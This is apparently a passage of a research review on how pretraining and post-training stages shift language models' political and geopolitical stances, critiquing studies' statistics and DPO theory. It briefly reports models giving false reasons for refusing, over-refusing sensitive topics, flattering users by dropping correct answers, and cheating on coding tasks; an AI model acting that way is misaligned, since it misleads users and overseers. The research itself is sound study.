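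Dai and colleagues gave models an easier task, repeating Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, and average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. On subjects that are sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the time and GPT-5 0.4%. Rates also changed without notice, as when GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from none to 20% between two rounds of testing in early September 2025. The reasons given for refusing were unreliable. The stated reason in 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals, including one for an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, was the length of the text, but the model repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

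None of these five studies of political refusals tested a base model, so their results don't show whether post-training caused the refusals. The Oversight Board's researchers switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, but the refusals could still come from the pretraining text, post-training or deliberate restrictions. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows which features of a request the models respond to, but not when they learned to do so. Pan and Xu suspect Chinese regulation but say their data can't establish it.

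*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) and *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* do include base models, but they compare refusals of harmful requests, not contested questions, before and after post-training.

The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make. Liu and colleagues' experiment has 216 political requests, and two of the models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, have public base versions. Giving those base models the same requests, and counting unusable text separately from refusals, would show how much of the sensitivity to China was there before post-training.

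## What did seven model pairs show on disputes between countries?

Bladon and Bent (2026) compared models' preferences between countries before and after post-training, a comparison still missing for refusals on subjects sensitive in China. They tested seven model pairs from seven developers, all with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt described a dispute in which two countries had acted in comparable ways, and the model had to choose A or B to indicate whose action was more justified.

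The 79 scenarios covered subjects such as airspace, sovereignty and technology, in English, French and Chinese. They involved eight countries (China, the United States, Japan, Canada, France, Indonesia, Venezuela and Australia), which can form 28 pairs. The test also swapped the countries' positions, so that a model's preference for the letter A wouldn't count as a preference for a country.

Bladon and Bent also asked the opposite question, whose action was unjustified. A model that favours China should answer the first question with China and the second with China's opponent. If it names China both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. They checked each scenario across all 42 combinations of 14 models and three languages, and kept the 31 of 79 scenarios where the two answers pointed in opposite directions in at least 70% of combinations.

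The filter is sensible, but it may favour large shifts. A model without preferences passes or fails by chance, so which scenarios stay depends largely on the models with strong preferences, which are mostly post-trained. The results still hold at other thresholds. At 50%, 75 scenarios pass and every reported effect keeps its direction. At 90%, only 18 pass and the scores for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 barely change.

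A similar check removed a whole model pair, DeepSeek-LLM 7B. If a model has a real preference, its scores on the two opposite questions should be negatively correlated, as they were for post-trained Qwen (−0.62). DeepSeek's correlation was +0.91 in the base model and +0.06 in the chat model.

### The scores

The main measure is the average log-odds of siding with China against the other country, where zero is neutral. The table gives the results for English prompts.

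| Model | Developer's country | Base | Post-trained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | France | near 0 | −2.77 | about −2.3 to −2.6 |
| Llama | United States | near 0 | −0.96 | negative |
| Gemma | United States | near 0 | −1.01 | negative |

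Qwen's final score of +2.91 corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour, or a probability of 95%. The base model started at 46%, and the shift of 3.06 multiplied the odds by about 21. Bladon and Bent's abstract describes the shift in odds as 18-fold, but that figure is the model's final odds.

The 95% probably overstates how often Qwen would side with China. Its scores ranged from +0.54 in disputes over technology to +4.95 in disputes over sovereignty, which correspond to probabilities of 63% and 99%. Converting the average of those two scores to a probability gives 94%, while averaging the two probabilities gives 81%.

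Bladon and Bent found no difference in bias between politically charged subjects and the rest, and they conclude that the bias is broad. Qwen, for example, averaged +3.10 on the charged subjects and +3.09 on the others. But the charged group includes both technology and sovereignty, so its average hides the widest spread in the data.

Qwen's preference doesn't depend on facts about real countries. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with eight invented ones, Qwen rated Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, highest (+0.88) and Bretherland, which sounds English, lowest (−1.03). Mistral rated Bretherland highest.

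### Do the shifts follow the developer's country?

Six of the seven shifts, all but Yi's, went in the direction Bladon and Bent associate with the developer's country, towards China for Chinese developers and away from it for Western ones. If each shift were a coin toss, the probability of at least six fitting this pattern would be 8/128, or 0.0625. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to 0.125, which is weak evidence by the usual standard of 0.05.

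A second test also uses the size of the shifts. It counts shifts in the expected direction as positive and the others as negative, then checks whether the average differs from zero. It gives p = 0.032, because Qwen and Mistral moved a long way in the expected direction and Yi moved only slightly in the other. But with seven values, the test depends heavily on the assumption that shifts follow a bell curve, and two developers account for much of the average.

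A model can shift towards China and still end up neutral or slightly against it. GLM rose from −1.47 to −0.10, which is close to neutral and, if anything, slightly unfavourable to China (p = 0.03). Baichuan's final score of +0.17 is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Yi's results varied by opponent. It favoured Canada (−1.80) and France (−1.55) over China, slightly favoured China over Japan (+0.28), and didn't show the same tilt against China when the opponent was the United States.

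For the Western models, the test measures only whether they score China lower, not whether they prefer their developer's own country. Mistral, Llama and Gemma were least unfavourable to China when its opponent was the United States, and most unfavourable when its opponent was Indonesia, Canada or Australia. If American developers had given their models a preference for America, one would expect the reverse.

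A larger study found no link with the developer's country. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests for help gaining power or taking it from someone else. They varied the nationalities of the user and the person affected, including pairs from opposite sides of the US–China divide. When a request would only weaken its target, the odds of a refusal were 17% lower if the target was on the American side. American and Chinese models showed the same tendency, and the differences were small, at most 1.7 percentage points in the refusal rate.

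Martorell and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't refute a claim about how post-training shifts a model. A model can move towards its developer's country and still end up neutral, as GLM did. But the results are evidence against the broader idea that post-trained models generally favour their developer's country.

On some real disputes, the developer's country may matter more. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine post-trained models about 24 political issues. DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on all five questions about China, including those on Xinjiang, Tibet and the South China Sea, while the other eight models mostly opposed it. Bladon and Bent's matched scenarios deliberately leave out Xinjiang, Taiwan and similar subjects, so they may miss the preferences that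 Chinese developers have most reason to train.

### How far can the readings be trusted?

Mistral's base score is barely usable because its answer coverage is very low. The post-trained score of −2.77 does not have this problem, so Mistral clearly ended up unfavourable to China, but it is uncertain how far post-training moved it.

GLM's base model had strong preferences between countries, with a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points. Post-training cut this to 3.8, whereas it widened the spread in every other family. The base model's preferences may come from instruction data, but the developers' paper, *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), doesn't settle this. It describes about ten trillion tokens of web pages, Wikipedia, books, code and research papers, and mentions no instruction data in that mixture.

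Because of this anomaly, Bladon and Bent leave GLM out of their general statements about base models. They still count its shift among the six that fit, although they calculate that shift from the same suspect base score. Without GLM, five of six fit and the sign test gives p = 0.22. Without Mistral as well, four of five fit and p rises to 0.375.

The direction of Yi's shift depended on the scoring method. Without the opening bracket that raised the chat version's coverage, Yi scored −0.22, a shift of +0.25 towards China. With the bracket, it scored −0.72, a shift of −0.25, away from China. The chat version of GLM put nearly all its probability on a line break, which looked like a refusal, but it gave an answer letter once the line break was supplied.

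The prompts weren't identical either. Only the post-trained models received a sentence saying that the situation was difficult, that both sides had valid perspectives and that the model should choose anyway. Bladon and Bent tested the effect of this hedge on Qwen and Mistral by removing it from the post-trained models and, separately, adding it to the base models. The shift stayed between +3.20 and +3.35 for Qwen and between −2.27 and −2.58 for Mistral. (These figures differ slightly from the main ones.)

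This rules out the hedge as the cause of the two largest shifts. It is weak evidence about the small ones, because an effect of 0.3 would be larger than Yi's whole shift and most of Baichuan's. The post-trained models also answered inside their chat templates, and the hedge test doesn't remove the templates' effect.

Qwen's preference also weakened when Bladon and Bent told it, in one sentence, to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved. Its score on the "justified" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, a larger shift than post-training produced in GLM, Baichuan or Yi.

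A more serious doubt arises when the models give reasoning before they choose. Bladon and Bent asked each post-trained model to write one or two sentences of reasoning first, and collected 60 answers per model. Qwen then sided with China only about half the time, because it nearly always chose B and justified whichever country was listed as B. The probabilities of the two letters, averaged over both orders, still favoured China, but by 0.84 instead of 2.91.

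Mistral still chose China only a quarter of the time. GLM moved in an unexpected direction, from a near-neutral −0.10 to −2.47 after it wrote out its reasons. When Bladon and Bent replaced those reasons with a fixed neutral text, the score was only −0.32, so the model's own reasoning produced most of the change.

The base models were not given this written test, so the shifts in this format are unknown. For Qwen, the forced-choice figure is good evidence that post-training changed the probabilities of the answer letters, but much weaker evidence about which country Qwen would defend in a reply to a user.

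### Prompts in French and Chinese

The best-supported language effect is that post-trained Mistral, made in France, favoured France only when the prompt was in French. Its score for France was 1.91 higher in French than in English (p < 0.0001), which multiplies the odds by almost seven. But the base model had too little coverage to show that post-training created the difference.

For Chinese prompts there is no reliable general effect. Five of the seven post-trained models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, which happens easily by chance (p = 0.45). To find out whether the prompt language changes the measured shift, one also has to subtract the base model's response to the language:

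language effect on the shift = (post-trained − base, in Chinese) − (post-trained − base, in English)

On average, the post-trained models responded to Chinese no differently from their base models (p = 0.66). Bladon and Bent therefore call the general effect only suggestive.

They also split the prompt into a scenario and a question and varied the language of each. The table gives the scores for China on the "justified" question.

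| Scenario | Question | Qwen, post-trained | Mistral, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | +3.09 | −3.02 |
| Chinese | English | +2.52 | −0.03 |
| English | Chinese | +2.40 | −1.09 |
| Chinese | Chinese | +1.86 | −0.07 |

Prompting in Chinese made Mistral much less unfavourable to China and Qwen less favourable, so both scores moved towards zero. A model that reads Chinese poorly would also score closer to zero because it would fail at the task. That is a plausible explanation for Mistral's shift but a poor one for Qwen's.

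Bladon and Bent attribute nearly all of Mistral's change to the language of the scenario, but in their figures, translating the question alone removes only about two thirds of the difference.

Claude, a language model, translated the prompts in the style of two news agencies, Xinhua for Chinese and AFP for French. Xinhua is a state agency, so a Chinese prompt differed from its English original in journalistic register as well as language. A model trained on a lot of Xinhua text might be responding to the register.

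Alali and colleagues found a broader effect in real disputes. When the countries in a conflict spoke different languages, the models they tested tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Changing the prompt's language altered the models' stances more effectively than any other method they tried. They take this as a sign that some of the bias comes from pretraining data, although they tested no base models.

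### Does the bias begin in pretraining or post-training?

Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training, not pretraining. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, argue that governments already influence models through the text used in pretraining. The experiments behind these claims varied different things, so the claims may not conflict.

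Waight and colleagues varied the pretraining and kept the post-training fixed. They further pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 examples of one of three kinds of text: newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government, other articles from state-controlled newspapers, or general Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each checkpoint's answers to 144 prompts about China were more favourable than those of a copy of Llama 2 that had received only the instruction tuning.

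After extra pretraining on 6,400 scripted examples, the answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction, and all the effects were smaller in English. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the copy without extra pretraining agreed, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted examples called China a democracy. The experiment gave similar results with Llama 3.1 8B.

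The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training. The scripted articles came at the very end of pretraining, when text probably has more influence. But such articles do occur in real training data. In CulturaX, a public collection of web text, 1.64% of Chinese-language documents closely matched scripted articles or items from a state-run news app, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

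Commercial models show a pattern that fits this explanation. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On prompts that weren't about China, the split was roughly even. This evidence is indirect, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-3.5's training data contained.

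The findings are compatible because pretraining text and post-training can each change a model's answers when the other stays the same. Waight and colleagues show this for pretraining text, and Bladon and Bent show it for post-training. Neither study measured how much each contributes in a commercial model, and the contributions may not simply add up. When Waight and colleagues translated the instruction data into Chinese, the effect of the scripted articles shrank, so post-training can partly determine how much pretraining text influences the answers.

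The evidence doesn't support the "not in pretraining" half of Bladon and Bent's conclusion. That half depends on the base models' near-neutral scores, but a neutral score can't exclude a latent lean, one the model has but the test doesn't bring out. As with Rozado's political tests, random answers pull the score towards the centre. A base model with a lean of +3 towards China that picked a letter at random 95% of the time would score only +0.09.

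The experiment with scripted articles shows how easily this could mislead. Waight and colleagues tuned their checkpoints on instructions so that the models could answer questions. Someone who gave the A/B test to those checkpoints before and after the tuning might find that a neutral model became favourable to China and blame the English instructions, even though the lean would have come from the articles.

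Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't tell whether post-training created a bias or made an existing one measurable. They think Qwen's results suggest that it created one, and the numbers give this some support. Reading the scenarios more reliably would enlarge an existing lean but not reverse it, and Qwen's base score was slightly negative. With the strictest filter it was −0.13, give or take 0.20, so the true value could be as high as +0.07. Even then, post-training would have had to magnify it more than fortyfold to reach +3.05. The invented example shows that this is possible, but only if the base model's answers barely depend on the scenario.

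Even Qwen's base model reflects earlier assistants as well as the web. According to Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the model's pretraining data included text written by an earlier assistant, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, mainly on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Earlier assistants also scored documents for quality and helped to balance the subjects. If those assistants favoured China, the base model's score showed little sign of it.

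Even if post-training caused the result, Alibaba may not have intended it. Bladon and Bent note that training for helpfulness or harmlessness could change a model's preferences between countries as a side effect. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists debiasing among the aims of the final stage of reinforcement learning, alongside truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

Work on domestic politics suggests a better way to look for a latent lean. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way as its later checkpoints, but more weakly. They also compared the models' stances on eight policy issues with those in their training documents. The correlation was 0.91 between the base model and the text from its late pretraining phase, and 0.96 between the SFT checkpoint and the SFT data. A correlation depends on the pattern across issues, not the size of the scores, so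 it can detect a lean that looks negligible on average. These correlations don't prove that the documents caused the stances, and the study covered issues such as welfare and migration, not disputes between countries.

A researcher could apply the same approach to the seven pairs by correlating each base model's scores for the eight countries with the post-trained model's scores. If a base model already ranked the countries in roughly the same order, even with only small differences between their scores, post-training probably amplified an existing preference. A correlation near zero would be harder to interpret, unless the base model could also identify the country at fault in scenarios where the fault is clear.

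## At which stage of post-training do the answers move?

The country study compared base models with finished assistants, so it couldn't show which stage of post-training moved the answers. Bhatia and colleagues ran the stages themselves and tested the models at intervals. They conclude that SFT largely sets a model's stances and that preference optimisation with ordinary data rarely changes them. But in Olmo 3, several changes in behaviour happen mainly during DPO. These findings are compatible, because the effect of a stage depends on its data and training method.

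### Tracking stances during training

Bhatia and colleagues started from the 3B and 8B Llama 3 base models and the 4B and 8B Qwen 3 base models. For SFT they used either WildChat, about 256,000 examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, about 47,000 tasks with answers by an older OpenAI model. They then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO, using about 61,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, which contains judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) resembles DPO but has no reference copy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and the training signal fades once the chosen answer's average exceeds the other's by a set margin.

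At each saved checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to each of the 550 questions, and GPT-4o estimated the probability of each stance. Averaging over the 50 questions on a topic gives v(s), the share of stance s. The drift magnitude between an earlier checkpoint t and a later one t′ is the change in that share:

M(s) = v(s) at t′ − v(s) at t

Drift time is the fraction of a stage's training steps that pass before a stance's share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value in that stage. A short drift time shows fast learning only if the drift magnitude is large, because a share that barely changes is close to its highest or lowest value from the start.

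The three drift magnitudes for a topic convert directly to total variation:

TV = ½ (|M(support)| + |M(neutral)| + |M(oppose)|)

The three changes add up to zero, so the stance that moves in the opposite direction from the other two must balance them exactly. Its change is therefore the largest of the three and equals the total variation. This shortcut works only with three stances. The average shift per question is at least this large, because Bhatia and colleagues average over a topic's questions before measuring the change.

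### SFT moves stances early

On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3B Llama model by 0.38, so the total variation was at least 0.38. Given the reported batch size and number of examples, the whole stage takes about 6,000 steps. The drift time was 0.09 of the stage, or about 540 steps. The first checkpoint came after 500 steps, so most of the change may have happened even earlier.

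SFT on Alpaca raised the same model's support for immigration by 0.15 and its neutral share by 0.01, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16, which is also the total variation.

The choice of SFT data affected the models' stances. The two SFT models started from the same base and both learned to answer, but their neutral shares on immigration ended 0.37 apart. Because SFT comes first, some of its effect could still come from the base model learning to answer at all.

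The stances in the training data support this. Bhatia and colleagues retrieved training examples similar to their test questions and found that 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined, 62% resembled refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. Much of the rise of 0.38 may therefore be a growing tendency to avoid the question, learned from the answers of GPT-3.5, which had acquired it in its own post-training.

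### Ordinary preference data moves them less

The table shows the total variation after preference training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. The changes are small compared with the effect of WildChat, but SimPO moved the answers on immigration slightly more than SFT on Alpaca had moved those of the 3B Llama model. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27, mostly by replacing neutral answers, and many users would notice a change of that size.

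Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller shifts to a low value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually take similar stances. In both preference datasets, most pairs differ in features such as length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration, training makes one supportive answer more likely and another less likely, so the overall level of support changes little.

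### What happens when the pairs disagree

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the experiment always used the supporting answer as the chosen one, and the other always used the opposing answer.

On immigration, DPO raised the 3B Llama model's support by 0.53 in the first version and its opposition by 0.46 in the second. On abortion, the corresponding rises were 0.84 and 0.90. Preference training can therefore move stances further than SFT did when there is a clear value gap.

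Converted to total variation and averaged over all 11 topics, the reported results are:

| Model and SFT data | Chosen side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | support | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | oppose | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | support | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | oppose | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Llama or Qwen, Alpaca | support | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
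| Llama or Qwen, Alpaca | oppose | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The last two rows aren't attributed to one specific model because the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen after training on Alpaca, but different drift times. At least one of the two sets of magnitudes is presumably a mistake.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances learned in SFT, that DPO amplifies the chosen stance and that SimPO has modest effects. The WildChat rows fit this, but in the models fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO moved the answers towards opposition more than DPO did. One possible reason is that PPO learns from answers the model writes during training. A model that stays neutral on nearly everything rarely writes an opposing answer for PPO to reward, whereas the Alpaca models took sides more often.

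The methods also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. DPO's rate was 10⁻⁵, twenty times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of its large effect may come from the learning rate rather than the method. The higher rate also strengthens the argument about ordinary data, since even with it DPO moved stances by only 0.10 to 0.13 on UltraFeedback.

### What β does in DPO

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to its reference model and a larger β allows bigger changes. This reverses the usual reading and conflicts with their own DPO equation.

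Suppose that answer A is the chosen one in a share p of the comparisons between answers A and B. The DPO loss is then lowest when

D = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

where D is the change in the log-odds of A against B, measured from the reference copy. If A wins 70% of the comparisons, D is 8.5 with β at 0.1 and 1.7 with β at 0.5. From an even split, the first change would raise A's probability to 99.98% and the second to 84%. A larger β therefore keeps the trained model closer to its reference copy.

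Bhatia and colleagues say that experiments with several values of β support their reading. That is possible in a run that stops early, because the first training steps are proportional to β and a larger value can speed up the start. Such a result would reflect how fast the model moved, not where training was taking it. (Common optimisers also cancel much of this difference in step size.)

Their explanation for why DPO moves some stances only part of the way has a similar problem. They argue that the training signal is strongest when the reference copy already assigns the chosen answer a high probability. But the model starts training identical to its reference copy, so the loss at first gives every pair the same weight, however likely its answers are. A simpler explanation is that the same change in log-odds moves a rare answer's probability less. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability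 of 0.40 to 0.83, but one of 0.05 only to 0.28.

### When the training data contain both sides

In the synthetic dataset one side always won, but real training data usually mix opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied political refusals, varied the mixture in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took questions from OpinionQA on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

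They trained three base models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

In the main experiment, only the last stage used the mixture under test, and every earlier stage used a balanced set.

Their agreement score is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's. If a model gives the Democrats' majority answer on 72 questions, the Republicans' on 18 and neither on 10, its agreement with Democrats is 72/90, or 0.80. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data did. If 70% of the examples had Democratic answers, this model's amplification is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10.

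All three models amplified the imbalance in the training set when asked reworded versions of its questions. On new questions they leaned the same way but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once more than about 70% of the training examples came from one side.

Counting only a model's top answer could by itself produce amplification, because an answer the model gives 70% of the time would be counted 100% of the time. But Liu and colleagues got the same result when they used the full answer distributions.

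The training path mattered more than the model or the demographic group. SFT alone and the two paths ending in DPO amplified most, and the two paths ending in GRPO amplified least. For DPO, the formula for D predicts strong amplification, because a small β turns a 70% majority in the data into near certainty. The SFT objective doesn't predict strong amplification, because its loss is lowest when the model's answers match the data's 70–30 split.

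GRPO trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question, so it provides little training signal when the answers are nearly all the same. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that a later GRPO stage has little effect, which would explain why amplification was weakest when GRPO came after DPO.

Amplification nearly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. They still learned a preference, but their agreement scores rose roughly in line with each group's share of the data.

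### Which paths can undo a preference

Liu and colleagues next took 11 Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 and tried to bring each back to 0.50. A second round of SFT worked for all 11 when 40% to 60% of the new data was Democratic answers. DPO on a balanced set left the checkpoints close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples.

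The two loss functions explain this difference. SFT on balanced data moves the model towards an even split from any starting point. DPO data instead determine how far the model moves from its reference copy, the SFT model. Balanced data make p equal to 0.5, so D is 0 and the loss is lowest when the model hasn't moved. To bring a model from 99% back to 50%, D has to be −4.6. By the formula, the opposing answer then has to be preferred in 61% of the pairs with β at 0.1, or 91% with β at 0.5.

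From some starting points, no mixture could restore balance on paths that included GRPO. GRPO has no opposing answers to reward when the model always takes one side. DPO followed by GRPO kept the most of the initial preference.

Early training could still affect how easily a prompt changed a model's answers, even when it no longer showed in the agreement score. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that had been neutral after both stages switched on 58% of questions, while those that had first learned a partisan preference and then become neutral switched on only 5–7%.

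Liu and colleagues did not score the base models, so their results show how each method responds to a given mixture of opinions, but not how far it moves a model from its base.

### How much political text each stage contains

Ceron and colleagues found political text at every stage of Olmo 3's training that they examined, although developers rarely build a training set around political opinions. Their study also covers two other models. Across all its pretraining sets, about 5.4% of documents were politically engaged, compared with about 2.5% in Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data. The political text in post-training is more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 4.46 to 1 in the DPO data, a lower ratio than in the SFT data but a higher one than in any pretraining set.

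Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues. The SFT data contained significantly stronger positions than the pretraining text on five issues, and the DPO data did on three. If more one-sided data move a model further, this suggests that SFT is the stage that strengthens Olmo 3's lean most.

The DPO figure is harder to interpret because it is a ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning answers, while DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. If both answers lean left equally, training on the pair can leave the model's politics unchanged, as Bhatia and colleagues describe for ordinary preference data.

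Olmo 3's stances correlate with its training data at 0.93 after DPO and at similar levels in the earlier stages, but this doesn't show which stage mattered most either. The pretraining sets of different models correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and all the sets in the study lean the same way on each issue. A model whose stances match one set will therefore tend to match the others, including sets it wasn't trained on.

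Labels such as "political" and "neutral" can also miss data that affect a model's politics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with answers slanted to the left or the right, and its views also shifted on subjects far from economics. They found similar effects with questions about musical preferences, such as a preference for country music, and with practical finance questions.

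Liu and colleagues found that opinions can spread from one model to another through training data that contains no opinions. They had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including one of school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the partisan lean in every case, even when they came from a different model family.

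### SFT in a commercial model

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a research note from 2026, makes a similar claim about much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared these models with the released ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. Both versions scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and cheating at programming tasks. This surprised the researchers, who warn against applying the result to other model families.

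Google DeepMind's note gives no scores for the pretrained models before SFT, so, as one reader pointed out, it is unclear how much SFT contributed and how much was already there after pretraining. Another reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning might be weak on safety, in which case another company's could matter more. The tests also contained no political questions, so they support Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion only by analogy.

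A behaviour can be hard to remove even when the responsible stage is known. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing SFT examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. One trait it covers is a tendency to express negative emotion.

### Changes that arrive with DPO

DPO can change a model substantially even when no single preference pair looks relevant to the change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

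The preference data contained no obvious examples of a model giving in to users. But in about half of Olmo 3's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, and the larger model was about 22 times as likely to give in. Training on those pairs alone raised Olmo's rate to 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%, well below its level after SFT.

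SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect depended on the contrast between the two answers. But DPO doesn't always raise the rate. In the released Tülu 3 8B, whose preference data came from a varied pool of models, the rate fell slightly at the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with answers from the same two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

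This limits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation. A low value gap in each pair doesn't guarantee a small shift, because slight differences that all point the same way can add up over more than 100,000 pairs. A judge that labels both answers "neutral" wouldn't detect these differences.

Post-training can make a model give in more on opinions as well as on factual questions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much stating an opinion in the prompt raises a model's agreement with it. In Olmo 3.1 32B, this effect grew from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage. After such a change, the slant of a contested question influences the answer more.

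*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) reports another preference that appeared at the DPO stage. The prompt is a user's message that describes a harmless task and a harmful one, says that a coin toss will decide which to request, and stops just before the result. A model with no preference should give heads and tails equal probability, but many assistants give a higher probability to whichever result leads to the harmless task.

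In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, this bias was absent in the base model and after SFT, then rose sharply with DPO. It didn't appear at any stage in the version trained to reason at length, although that version also went through DPO. Nguyen suggests that the preference data explains the difference. The pairs for the Instruct model compared an assistant's conversational replies, while those for the reasoning model compared the quality of reasoning.

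Post-training can also narrow the range of answers at more than one stage. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) sent 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random butterfly, to Olmo 3 7B, 30 times each. They counted the requests that got the same answer in more than 65% of attempts.

| Checkpoint | Requests with one dominant answer | Rise from the stage before |
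|---|---|---|
| Base | 17.8% | – |
| SFT | 35.8% | 18.0 points |
| DPO | 46.2% | 10.4 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 5.3 points |

SFT accounts for just over half of the total rise, though part of that step may be due to the different prompt format used for the base model. Most of the new dominant answers depended on the wording. When Vo and colleagues placed the same choice in everyday situations, the share of requests with a dominant answer that persisted rose only slightly, from 9.8% in the base model to 12.6% in the final one.

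### Data, method and scale

The evidence suggests that SFT on a large set of assistant answers usually makes the first big change in a model's stances. Later preference training mostly preserves that change if the preferred and rejected answers don't consistently differ in stance. When they do, whether openly as in Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic data or subtly as in Olmo 3's data, DPO can also change the model's stances substantially.

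The training data seem to matter more than the stage. WildChat and Alpaca moved the same base model to different stances, two sets of preference pairs had opposite effects on Tülu 3, and DPO gave only one of two Olmo models a harmlessness bias. The amount of data may matter too, since Olmo 3's preference set has about 260,000 pairs and Bhatia and colleagues used about 61,000. In the study that ranked 265 values in Olmo 3 7B, DPO changed the rankings for direct answers about as much as SFT did, and partly in the opposite direction.

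When stages move a model in opposite directions, their percentage shares of the overall change are not meaningful. If SFT raises support for a policy by 0.30 and DPO lowers it by 0.20, the overall change is 0.10, and SFT appears to account for 300% of it. A study of stages should therefore report the change at each stage, along with the distance from the base model to the final one.

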